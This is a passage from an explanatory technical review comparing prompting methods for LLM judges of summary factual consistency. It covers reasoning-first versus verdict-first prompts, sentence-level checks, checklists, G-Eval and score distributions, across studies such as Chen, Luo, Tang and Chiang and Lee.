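Two of the five gains come from datasets that may not be good tests of factual consistency. Chen and colleagues chose not to use CoGenSumm, which has the largest gain, because its data come from a ranking experiment in which the two summaries in a pair can both be consistent or both be inconsistent. They also objected to Polytope, where some of the labelled errors are omissions or repetitions. The average gain on the other four datasets is about 3 points.

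Chen and colleagues found that asking for reasoning lowered balanced accuracy in 18 of 24 comparisons and raised it in six. In the score-only prompt, they asked the model whether "the following statement" could be inferred from the document. In the reasoning version, they told it to answer in two numbered steps, first "Try to find the supporting evidence from the document", then answer yes or no. The comparisons covered four models on three datasets, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

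Asking for reasoning lowered scores in all eight comparisons on SummEval. Without worked examples, the largest drop was for text-davinci-003, from 81.5% to 62.2%. The six gains were all on the freely worded XSum summaries. For instance, ChatGPT rose from 63.3% to 70.1% on XSumSota, and text-davinci-003 rose from 60.3% to 66.8% on XSumFaith.

ChatGPT therefore moved in opposite directions on SummEval. The two experiments differed in several ways:

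| | Luo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the summary consistent with the article? | Can the statement be inferred from the document? |
| Request for reasoning | Explain step by step, then answer | Find supporting evidence, then answer |
| Version of ChatGPT | March 2023 | Not stated |
| Summaries from SummEval | 850, about 80 of them inconsistent | 798, of which 79 inconsistent |
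| Score-only result | 76.5% | 65.3% |
| Result with reasoning | 83.3% | 59.9% |

The score-only results differ by 11 points, which is more than reasoning changed either of them. The two sets of summaries are very similar in size and make-up, so the difference is more likely to come from the wording of the question or the version of the model. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording on three other models by asking the same question in three ways, one sentence at a time. On SummEval, the standard deviation across wordings was 2 points for text-davinci-003, 5 for Flan-T5 and 10 for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model meant for programming. They did not run this test on ChatGPT, but an 11-point difference from wording would be consistent with the results for the more sensitive models.

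Chance also matters because the dataset has so few inconsistent summaries. Each one changes balanced accuracy by about 0.6 points, so ChatGPT's loss of 5.4 points could come from missing eight or nine more of them, and its gain of 6.8 points in the other experiment from catching eleven more. Sampling error alone can move a score on this dataset by about 5 points either way, but it can't plausibly explain the 19 points that text-davinci-003 lost.

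Luo and colleagues counted hedged answers such as "partially consistent" as "no", which may have favoured the reasoning prompt. ChatGPT usually erred by passing bad summaries. If asking it to explain made it hedge more often, some of those hedges would have counted as caught errors. Luo and colleagues don't report how often it hedged under each prompt.

Their result is also weak evidence that reasoning itself helps, because ChatGPT often stated its conclusion first despite the instruction. In those cases, any benefit must have come from the request itself. Chen and colleagues' numbered steps were better at getting the evidence written first, at least in the example they print. The experiment with the losses is therefore the cleaner test of whether writing something down before deciding helps, although the only writing it tested was a search for support.

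### GPT-4 with reasoning first or evidence last

Chen and colleagues did not try the evidence prompt on GPT-4, but Laban and colleagues compared prompts for GPT-4 in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, the preprint that introduced SummEdits. They picked 150 summary sentences from the synthetic part of FactCC, where a program makes the errors. Of these, 25 were correct, and the other 125 were split evenly among five kinds of error: a wrong date, name, number or pronoun, or an altered negation.

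They used three prompts of each type and averaged the results. The plain prompts briefly described the task, the reasoning-first prompts asked for intermediate steps, and the verdict-first prompts asked for an answer followed by evidence. Some of the reasoning-first and verdict-first prompts also contained worked examples. They tested twelve models with all three types, and the table gives balanced accuracy for the six strongest, excluding text-davinci-002.

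| Model | Plain | Reasoning-first | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| ChatGPT | 84.3% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 82.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Bard | 79.3% | 82.0% | 71.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4% | 79.7% | 77.2% |

Asking for reasoning before the verdict improved the scores of eight of the twelve models, but it lowered GPT-4's score, the highest with a plain prompt, by 5.6 points. The set has only 25 correct sentences, so wrongly rejecting one lowers balanced accuracy by 2 points, and GPT-4's loss could come from rejecting about three more of them. The errors were also unusually easy for software to find, since a trained checker scored 96.8% on the same sentences, far above such checkers' scores on real summaries.

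The preprint's text and table conflict on whether prompts should ask for the verdict or the reasoning first. According to the text, verdict-first prompts did better for eight of the twelve models, but in the table, reasoning-first prompts did better for ten, including GPT-4. Swapped column headings wouldn't explain this, because correcting them would give verdict-first prompts ten wins, not eight. The text and table also conflict on worked examples, which helped eight of twelve models according to the text but only four of these twelve in the table. The text may describe an earlier set of results.

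The published paper, *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), doesn't resolve the contradiction because it leaves out the prompt comparison and uses a single plain prompt for every language model. Laban and colleagues argue that a prompt chosen on one benchmark may not work as well on another, and that a common prompt keeps differences in prompt tuning from affecting the comparison between models. The preprint is therefore some evidence that GPT-4 did not need a reasoning prompt to do well on simple errors, but it is a poor basis for choosing between asking for reasoning before the verdict and asking for evidence after it.

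### An explanation after the verdict

Tang and colleagues ran a larger test of verdict-first prompts on the interview and council-meeting summaries in TofuEval. In one condition, the judge read the transcript and one sentence of the summary and answered only "Yes" or "No". In the other, it had to start with "Yes." or "No." and then give a reason in at most 50 words. They ran each prompt three times, combined the sentence verdicts into one verdict per summary, and averaged the scores.

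Asking for an explanation barely changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy, which moved by between −0.2 and +1.2 points on the four sets of summaries. GPT-3.5 gained half a point on one set and lost 1.3 to 4.2 points on the others. Among the open models, Vicuna-13B fell to the level of guessing, while three others improved by 1.5 to 2.7 points on average, though none of the three scored much above 60% on any set.

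Asking GPT-4 for an explanation seems to have barely affected its result, which is what one would expect if a strong judge's answer is more or less fixed before it starts responding.

Asking for an explanation did make the weaker judges less consistent. Tang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each model agreed with itself over the three runs. GPT-4 stayed above 0.9 with and without explanations. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.57 to 0.44 on the interviews and from 0.59 to 0.51 on the council meetings. Vicuna-13B fell from 0.38 to 0.00 on the meetings, which means its runs agreed no more than they would by chance. Tang and colleagues suspect that having to explain makes the task more complex. When the verdict comes before the explanation, the extra randomness must come from the longer instructions.

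They also ran a small trial that asked for the explanation first, and report that it made no difference. But the models still tended to open with a verdict such as "This summary is factually consistent with the document" and explain it afterwards, much as ChatGPT had done for Luo and colleagues. The trial was effectively a second test of verdict-first output, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the models had examined the evidence before giving a verdict.

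### Why might reasoning make a verdict worse?

Chen and colleagues suggest that checking a summary takes less reasoning than the arithmetic and symbolic puzzles on which chain of thought had its early successes. That would explain why reasoning fails to help, but not why it lowers the score by 19 points, because an unnecessary step should leave the score roughly unchanged.

The pattern of gains doesn't fit well either. The two XSum sets should demand about the same amount of inference. Yet the evidence prompt raised text-davinci-003 by 6.5 points on XSumFaith and lowered it by 8.6 on XSumSota. (XSumFaith has only 60 consistent summaries in this test, so small changes there mean little. ChatGPT's gain of 2.2 points could come from three summaries.)

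More specifically, the instruction to look for *support* may bias the judge towards a yes. Given the invented summary from the first section, "The Eiffel Tower closed on Monday and will reopen on Tuesday," a judge looking for support can quote the article's sentence about the Monday closure and pass the summary. When a news summary reuses the article's wording, the judge can nearly always find such a sentence to quote, which would fit the losses on SummEval.

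But looking for support can also expose an error. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a garbled summary named the video game Space Invaders as the founder of a Japanese wrestling organisation. While looking for evidence, text-davinci-003 wrote that the founder was Antonio Inoki, then answered no. A judge might even become too strict, rejecting a three-sentence summary because no single passage supports all of it.

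Comparing the studies gives the suspicion some backing. Most scores rose when Luo and colleagues and the SummEdits preprint asked for reasoning in neutral terms, and most fell when Chen and colleagues asked for support. One model, text-davinci-003, gained 3 points in the preprint and lost 19 on SummEval. However, those two experiments used different summaries as well as different instructions, and none of the three teams directly compared a neutral prompt with a support-seeking one.

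Reasoning may also mainly change how strict the judge is, without making it much better at telling good summaries from bad. Suppose a judge passes 98% of the consistent summaries and catches 40% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 69%. If a reasoning prompt makes it stricter, so that it passes 90% and catches 60%, its balanced accuracy rises to 75%. The same change could lower the balanced accuracy of a judge that already rejects too many good summaries. If this explanation is right, the effect of reasoning should vary with the model and the dataset, as it does.

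Testing this requires the pass rate and the catch rate under both prompts. Luo and colleagues report them only for the step-by-step prompt, where ChatGPT passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries in every dataset but XSumFaith. Its balanced accuracy implies that it caught at most about 72% of the inconsistent summaries in SummEval and 54% in CoGenSumm, so ChatGPT was still lenient when told to reason. It is unknown whether it was even more lenient under the score-only prompt. Chen and colleagues report only balanced accuracy for their prompts.

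### Checking one sentence at a time

A prompt can specify what to check instead of leaving the model to decide. Chen and colleagues listed a summary's sentences as numbered statements and asked for a yes or no on each. The model wrote only these verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy on SummEval for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Whole summary | Evidence first | Sentence by sentence |
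|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.3% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.5% | 62.2% | 83.4% |
| code-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 56.1% | 76.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 70.9% |

Three of the four models improved, with or without two worked examples in the prompt, while Flan-T5 got worse in both cases. Unlucky wording doesn't explain the drop, since Flan-T5 averaged 76.7% over three wordings of the sentence-by-sentence prompt, well below its 85.2% on whole summaries. Chen and colleagues don't say why Flan-T5 differed from the other models.

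ChatGPT's 18-point gain looks smaller beside the results of Luo and colleagues, whose step-by-step prompt also scored 83.3% with ChatGPT on SummEval without splitting the summary. On FactCC, sentence-by-sentence checking scored 71.9%, compared with 79.5% for the step-by-step prompt and 74.7% for their score-only prompt. On FRANK, where Chen and colleagues split only the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, sentence-by-sentence checking scored 81.6% and the step-by-step prompt 82.6%. The studies differ too much to show which method is better, but much of the 18-point gain seems to have made up for an unusually low starting score.

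TofuEval provides a separate test with longer sources. Tang and colleagues had judges assess each summary as a whole and, separately, sentence by sentence, with one prompt per sentence. In the sentence-by-sentence version, a summary failed if the judge rejected any sentence.

| Judge and method | Interviews, main topic | Interviews, side topic | Council, main topic | Council, side topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
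| GPT-4, whole summary | 58.2% | 68.5% | 56.6% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, by sentence | 63.7% | 78.9% | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-3.5, whole summary | 55.0% | 71.2% | 51.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5, by sentence | 59.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 65.7% |

GPT-4 improved on all four sets, by 9 points on average and by 18 on the main topics of council meetings. GPT-3.5 did 5 points better with whole summaries on the side topics of interviews, although Tang and colleagues say that splitting was better for every model.

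Part of the benefit probably comes from asking about each sentence separately, which narrows the search for errors. GPT-4's main weakness on SummEdits was missing the altered detail. Splitting also makes a judge stricter, which does little harm if the judge is lenient. Even with sentence-by-sentence checks, GPT-4 missed 69% of the inconsistent summaries on the main topics of interviews and wrongly rejected only 3.5% of the consistent ones. For a judge that often rejects good sentences, the extra false alarms could outweigh the extra errors caught.

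Sentences can be split further into individual claims. The sentence "A walkout over pay has closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889" contains at least three: that the tower has closed, that a walkout over pay was the reason, and that the tower opened in 1889. Checking each claim separately would show that only the last lacks support. But a model first has to rewrite the sentence as separate claims, and it may drop a qualification or misidentify what a pronoun refers to.

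*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the 2025 study that introduced FaithJudge, found that GPT-4o did no better judging claim by claim than judging the whole summary, despite the extra work. GPT-4's gains on TofuEval therefore don't guarantee that a later model will benefit from splitting summaries into even smaller pieces.

### Fixed questions about the summary

A judge can also answer a fixed list of questions about the summary, each covering one kind of requirement. For the Eiffel Tower summary with the wrong reopening day, such a list might run as follows:

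- Does the article support every name and place in the summary? (Yes)
- Does the article support every date and number? (No)
- Does the article support what the summary says each person or organisation did? (Yes)
- Does the summary avoid adding causes that the article doesn't give? (Yes)

A checklist resembles reasoning first because the judge examines details before anyone draws a conclusion, but it also prevents the judge from skipping the dates because the names looked right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed such checklists in *CheckEval*, mainly to make ratings more reliable. They attribute the low agreement between different judge models to vague criteria and rating scales.

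*DecompEval* (2023) combines the answers into one verdict by putting the smaller questions and the model's answers back into the prompt and then asking the original yes-or-no question. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model can use its earlier answers, but it can still answer "yes" after finding an unsupported date.

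Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, leave the model out of the final step. Their method, BinEval, has a language model turn the description of the task into explicit requirements and then into yes-or-no questions, grouped by quality (consistency, fluency and so on). A judge answers each question independently. The score for a quality is the share of its questions with a yes:

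score = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The Eiffel Tower summary would score 3/4, or 0.75, for consistency. That may be a sensible rating, since a summary with one wrong day is better than one that is wrong throughout. But the score alone doesn't give a yes-or-no verdict, and under the strict rule this summary is inconsistent. Another problem with averaging is that adding questions about things the summary got right raises its score. A strict verdict based on the same answers would reject any summary with at least one "no", but then one badly worded question could fail many good summaries.

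BinEval's published results concern the average and measure its correlation with human labels, not balanced accuracy. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog post about the paper, reports that BinEval with Claude had the best average rank correlation on SummEval (0.563 across four qualities) and led on consistency. On QAGS, a benchmark of factual consistency, it only narrowly beat G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4 gives a single rating. These figures are good evidence that fixed questions can produce competitive ratings, but they don't establish that such questions catch more inconsistent summaries than a direct yes-or-no prompt does.

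When a judge disagrees with a reference, the separate answers still let a developer see which question caused the disagreement and rewrite that question. Cho and colleagues automated this by using disagreements with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to revise a weaker judge's prompt. According to NotesByLex, this improved the result for consistency on SummEval by 0.136. Such revision helps only if the instructions were unclear. Rewording the prompt won't help a judge that can't tell whether the article supports a date.

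## How does asking for an explanation change numerical ratings?

Asking for an explanation seems to help ratings more than yes-or-no verdicts, on which it had no consistent effect. In a 2023 experiment, the Pearson correlation between ChatGPT's consistency ratings and human ratings was 0.328 when the prompt asked for only a score and 0.537 when it asked for reasoning first. But about 70% of that gain appeared when the prompt simply stopped restricting the output to a number, even though ChatGPT still mostly replied with only a number. Later experiments, some on other tasks, suggest that reasoning first can also make ratings worse by erasing small differences between the judge's scores.

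### How G-Eval produces a rating

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced the rating method that many later experiments start from. For consistency, it works like this:

1. A person writes a short introduction to the task and a definition of consistency, with a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The researchers add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue with a checklist. The model does this once, before it sees any summary.
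3. For each summary, the model gets the introduction, the definition, the checklist, the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a form marked "scores ONLY" and a blank after the word "Consistency".
4. The rating is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks tokens according to their probabilities. If 20 runs give a summary twelve 5s and eight 4s, its rating is the average, 4.6.

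They call the checklist an "auto chain-of-thought", but it contains no reasoning about any particular summary. Haldar and colleagues still used prompts of this form in 2026. Their checklist for consistency adds little to the definition of consistency. Its steps are to identify the article's main facts, compare the summary with them, look for errors and assign a score.

With GPT-4, G-Eval's consistency ratings on SummEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.507 with human ratings and a Kendall correlation of 0.425. (Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of ratings.) UniEval, the best of the trained evaluators in the comparison, had correlations of 0.446 and 0.371. G-Eval with GPT-3.5 had 0.386 and 0.318, so its agreement with human ratings depended heavily on the model.

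### Five prompts for ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee took G-Eval's prompts apart to see which pieces mattered. They used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT and averaged 20 ratings per summary. Their "free text" prompt replaced the score-only form with a question, in effect "How consistent is the summary?", and gave the scale but set no rule for the output. These are the correlations for consistency on SummEval:

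| Prompt | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0.328 | 0.185 |
| Score-only with generated evaluation steps | 0.370 | 0.286 |
| Free output | 0.476 | 0.334 |
| Verdict-first | 0.473 | 0.337 |
| Reasoning-first | 0.537 | 0.340 |

Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates. They found no significant overall difference between the two orders. For consistency, the better order depended on the temperature, as these Pearson correlations show:

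| Temperature | Score-only with steps | Verdict-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.290 | 0.482 | 0.439 |
| 0.7 | 0.256 | 0.468 | 0.448 |
| 1.0 | 0.370 | 0.473 | 0.534 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 0.537 in one place and 0.534 in another.) The reasoning-first prompt beat the verdict-first prompt only at the highest temperature, but both beat G-Eval's score-only prompt at all three temperatures. The score-only prompt was also more sensitive to added instructions. When Chiang and Lee put general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless before the task, its correlation for consistency fell to 0.206, compared with 0.465 for the verdict-first prompt and 0.493 for the reasoning-first prompt.

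### Higher correlation without better ranking

Having ChatGPT reason first instead of leaving its output free raised the Pearson correlation by 0.061 but the Kendall correlation by only 0.006. The Kendall figure reflects only how ChatGPT ranked summaries of the same article, so reasoning first seems to have barely improved that ranking. Someone who wanted to pick the most consistent of several summaries would have gained little from the extra text.

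Pearson correlation can rise even when the ranking of the summaries stays the same. Suppose experts rate four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 1. Judge A rates them 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6, and judge B rates them 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 and 1.6. Both judges rank the summaries identically, so their Kendall correlation with the experts is the same. Their Pearson correlations are 0.77 and 0.99, because judge B scores the bad summary far below the others. Reasoning may have led ChatGPT to give even lower scores to summaries it already ranked low, which would help someone who rejects every summary below a fixed score.

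The ratings may also have become more comparable from one article to the next, which would raise the Pearson correlations because they cover all the articles together. Chiang and Lee's results for chatbot replies show how large this effect can be. For groundedness, or whether a reply relies on the facts supplied to the chatbot, going from score-only to free output raised the Pearson correlation by 0.205 over all replies together, but by only 0.081 when they computed it within each conversation and averaged the results. They don't report the same comparison for summaries.

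Kendall correlation also has an unusually low ceiling on this dataset. The usual correction for ties divides by the geometric mean of two counts: the pairs that the experts rate differently and the pairs that the judge rates differently. An article's 16 summaries form 120 pairs. If the experts give 15 summaries a 5 and one a 4, they separate only 15 of those pairs. A judge that gives 16 different ratings separates all 120. Even if it correctly puts the flawed summary last, its coefficient is only

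15 / √(15 × 120) = 0.35

A judge that gave the flawed summary a 4 and all the others a 5 would score 1. Averages over 20 runs produce fewer ties than single whole-number ratings, so ChatGPT's 0.34 is probably closer to the best possible result than it looks. The best possible result is higher for articles with several flawed summaries, and GPT-4 reached 0.425 with the same kind of averaging, so ChatGPT could still have done somewhat better.

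### Do generated evaluation steps help?

Adding the checklist to the score-only prompt improved ChatGPT's consistency ratings by both measures, and the Pearson gain was statistically significant. But it significantly lowered the Pearson correlation for fluency, from 0.361 to 0.319, and lowered the correlation for the groundedness of chatbot replies from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee were not surprised by the mixed results because the generated steps often just paraphrase the instructions.

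The checklist helped GPT-4 very little even in the original G-Eval experiment, where removing it lowered the Spearman correlation for consistency from 0.507 to 0.493. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, found no benefit. Their method, AutoCalibrate, shows GPT-4 some summaries with expert ratings and has it infer the experts' criteria. AutoCalibrate keeps the criteria that best reproduce those ratings, then has GPT-4 revise them using cases where its ratings were far from the experts'.

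On SummEval, GPT-4's Spearman correlation for consistency was 0.466 with no criteria in the prompt, 0.500 with tuned criteria, and 0.495 with tuned criteria plus generated steps. Adding the steps left the average over all four SummEval qualities at 0.523. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that such steps only clarify what the judge should look for, so they don't help when the criteria already make that clear.

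Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, similarly found that chain of thought, the reasoning a judge writes for each case, added very little when the prompt had clear criteria. They tested judges on general instruction-following tasks, not summaries. A weak or vague prompt may therefore make both checklists and explanations look more useful than they are.

### Why would an explanation after the number help?

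A verdict-first rating can't draw on the explanation that follows it, yet its Pearson correlation was 0.473, against 0.328 for score-only. Chiang and Lee conjecture that when ChatGPT "knows" it will have to explain a rating, it tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings closer to human ones are easier to explain. (Whether an easily justified rating is also an accurate one is a separate question.)

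If the conjecture is right, a verdict-first prompt should do better than free output, which usually produced a number and no justification. For consistency it did not, with 0.473 against 0.476. The results for the other qualities of summaries and chatbot replies are mixed:

| Quality | Free output | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.460 | 0.557 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.476 | 0.473 |
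| Summaries: fluency | 0.477 | 0.451 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.324 | 0.509 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.464 | 0.524 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.524 | 0.477 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.611 | 0.567 |
| Replies: groundedness | 0.563 | 0.580 |

The verdict-first prompt had the higher Pearson correlation for four qualities and the lower one for the other four. The large gains for the coherence and relevance of summaries fit the conjecture, but removing the score-only form is enough to explain the consistency result.

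This suggests that the format is the cause, perhaps because filling in a blank on a form is an awkward way for ChatGPT to express a judgment. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) offers some support. It tested a method that handles the output format separately from the task, and for Qwen models this raised the correlation with human ratings on SummEval, including those for consistency. The models already followed the required format in more than 99.7% of cases without the method, so the gain can't have come mainly from fixing incorrectly formatted answers.

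Haldar and colleagues found evidence that a judge can lose information when it turns its assessment into a number. They recorded the internal activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) just before each model gave its rating, and trained a simple classifier to predict the expert rating from them. For consistency, the classifier using Qwen's activations agreed with the experts more than Qwen's own ratings did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.694 versus 0.532). So a better prompt ending might improve Qwen's ratings without any further analysis of the summary. For Gemma, however, the model's own ratings agreed with the experts more than the classifier did (0.639 versus 0.557). The classifier also had the advantage of training on expert ratings, which neither judge had seen.

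The verdict-first prompt's advantage doesn't seem to depend on a wide spread in the sampled scores. If a score-only prompt makes ChatGPT give nearly every summary the same digit in all 20 runs, the averages will hardly differ, and asking for an explanation might produce finer ratings by making the digits vary more. But lowering the temperature reduces that variation, and the verdict-first correlation for consistency stayed between 0.468 and 0.482 at all three temperatures. The score-only prompt did get worse at lower temperatures, but it did worse at 0.7 than at 0.3, which the spread alone would not explain.

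An experiment could separate these accounts by keeping the instructions and criteria fixed, stopping the output after the number and varying only the end of the prompt:

- a form to fill in, marked "score only"
- a question about consistency, with an instruction to write only a number
- the same question, with a request for a number and then an explanation
- the same question, with a request for a number and then a list of the places named in the article.

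If the form is the problem, replacing it with the question should be enough to improve the ratings. If having to justify a rating helps, asking for an explanation should improve them further, while asking for place names should not. Recording the probabilities of all five digits would show whether an improvement comes from a change in the most likely score or only from a change in the spread. Chiang and Lee's free-output prompt can't separate these effects because it changed the wording and lifted the restriction on output at the same time.

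### The mean and the most likely score

Many judging systems record only the score that the model writes. At temperature 0, that is the most likely score, and it doesn't show how close the other scores were in probability. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that very different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score but different means.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much this matters for general preference and rating tasks, not summary factuality. Their data were pairs of chatbot answers with the better one labeled. They used four judges, from GPT-4o down to models with 7 billion parameters. In one setup, each judge rated the two answers separately on a scale of 1 to 9, and the higher-rated answer counted as its choice.

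Across all setups, the mean score picked the better answer more often than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from ties. On RewardBench, one of the two datasets, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs when it rated answers separately without reasoning. The means picked the right answer in 72% of those ties, compared with 50% by chance. *JudgeMoE* (2026) also reports that scores computed from the whole distribution usually do better than the single score a judge writes.

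For consistency on SummEval, Liu, Iter and colleagues found that using the weighted average instead of a single score with GPT-4 raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.501 to 0.507, but lowered the Kendall correlation from 0.459 to 0.425. They attribute the higher Kendall correlation for single scores to ties, not to better judging. When the experts have given nearly every summary of an article full marks, a judge that also gives many equal scores has an advantage on Kendall correlation.

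### How reasoning narrows the scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared prompts that ask for a brief explanation before the score with prompts that don't. For both judges whose spread they report, the score probabilities were more concentrated when the explanation came first. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, the average standard deviation of its scores fell from about 0.8 points without an explanation to 0.3 with one. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

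The narrowing happens because the model bases its score on the explanation it has just written. Before writing, it may give substantial probability to several scores. Once it has written that a text has one minor flaw, most of the probability goes to the score that fits this description, even if it might have described the text differently on another run.

Take the summary about the pay dispute from the first section (A) and a new summary of the same article (B):

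- Summary A: "A pay dispute has shut the Eiffel Tower, which will reopen on Wednesday."
- Summary B: "A pay dispute has shut the Eiffel Tower until Wednesday, and visitors will get refunds."

Summary B is slightly loose, because the article promises refunds only to people who had booked for Monday or Tuesday. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities, with none for scores of 1 or 2:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Mean |
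|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without reasoning | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.3 |
| B, without reasoning | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| A, after reasoning | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B, after reasoning | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.0 |

Without reasoning, the judge's most likely score is the same for both summaries, but the mean scores correctly rank A higher. When the judge reasons first, it writes that A is accurate but leaves out the refunds, and that B is mostly accurate but vague about who gets one. It then gives both summaries a 4, so the mean scores tie as well.

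In the experiments on chatbot answers, prompts without reasoning did better in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean score. These covered four judges, two ways of scoring and five test sets. The difference varied by model. With answers rated separately, dropping the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. On MT-Bench, the other dataset, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasoning. With Llama's most likely score in place of the mean, dropping the reasoning raised its RewardBench accuracy by only 2.6 points, which fits the idea that reasoning had removed information the mean could use.

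Reasoning could still be worth that loss when the task was hard for the judge. The smaller models usually needed reasoning when they had to pick the better of two answers without scoring them. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without.

### One explanation or many

Wang, Zhang and Choi had each judge write only one explanation per prompt, at temperature 0, so they did not test averaging over several. Chiang and Lee ran their reasoning-first prompt 20 times at temperature 1, so ChatGPT could write 20 different explanations for the same summary. If ten runs gave summary A one 3, five 4s and four 5s, its average would be 4.3 again. Averaging over different explanations can restore some of the differences that a single explanation removes, which may be why reasoning first did best for ChatGPT at the highest temperature.

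Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 on SummEval. They averaged ten ratings per summary at each temperature. When the model reasoned before rating, the correlation with human ratings rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell. When it didn't, the correlation fell steadily as the temperature rose. They think more varied explanations make the average more robust, much as when many weak estimates are combined.

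Even so, a single rating without reasoning at temperature 0 did better than their best setup with reasoning and several samples. Their results conflict with Chiang and Lee's on whether reasoning before rating is worthwhile, though both suggest that it works poorly at low temperatures.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) also found better agreement with human annotators when the score came before the explanation. Its judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, rated continuations of short texts, not summaries, on a scale from 0 to 2. Putting the score first also cut the output needed for each rating from about 150 tokens to 10, because the model can stop once it has given the score. AutoCalibrate shortened replies the same way in 2023. Its prompt for SummEval asked GPT-4 for a score and then its reasoning, but the settings cut the reply off after 20 tokens.

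## Do models trained to reason make better factuality judges?

Training a model to reason can make it a better factuality judge, but the gain depends heavily on the model. In the clearest test, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 out of 100 with its built-in reasoning on and 76.8 with it off. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did slightly worse on average than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. Raising the reasoning effort of a reasoning model has also barely changed its agreement with human raters on factuality.

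### What changes when reasoning is trained in

In 2023, a request for reasoning was just another instruction, and ChatGPT often responded by stating a verdict and then defending it. A reasoning model has learned to write its chain of thought first, usually through reinforcement learning. It makes several attempts at the same problem, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

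advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempts +1 and the wrong ones −1. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to do things that lead to right answers, such as rechecking a step.

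Some of the likely reasons for the 2023 losses therefore apply less, because the analysis comes before the verdict and the judge depends less on a prompt that may direct it to look for the wrong thing. But much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, because a program can easily check the answers. Skill at these problems does not necessarily help a judge notice that a summary has dropped the words "half of".

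Experiments with reasoning models also need a different design, because asking for only a score no longer turns the reasoning off. Researchers either compare a reasoning model with a similar non-reasoning model or use one model whose reasoning can be switched off or set to different effort levels.

### o3-mini against GPT-4o

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared GPT-4o with o3-mini at high effort. The table gives balanced accuracy with a prompt adapted from Luo and colleagues. It asks for step-by-step reasoning, so GPT-4o reasoned too, but only because the prompt told it to. (The RAGTruth summaries are by GPT-4, Llama 2 and other language models.)

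| Dataset | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| FaithBench | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Average | 77.4% | 76.2% |

The pattern was the same with two other prompts, where o3-mini-high was ahead by 0.5 to 2.9 points on AggreFact and FaithBench but behind by 1.1 to 2.8 on RAGTruth and by 6 to 7 on TofuEval.

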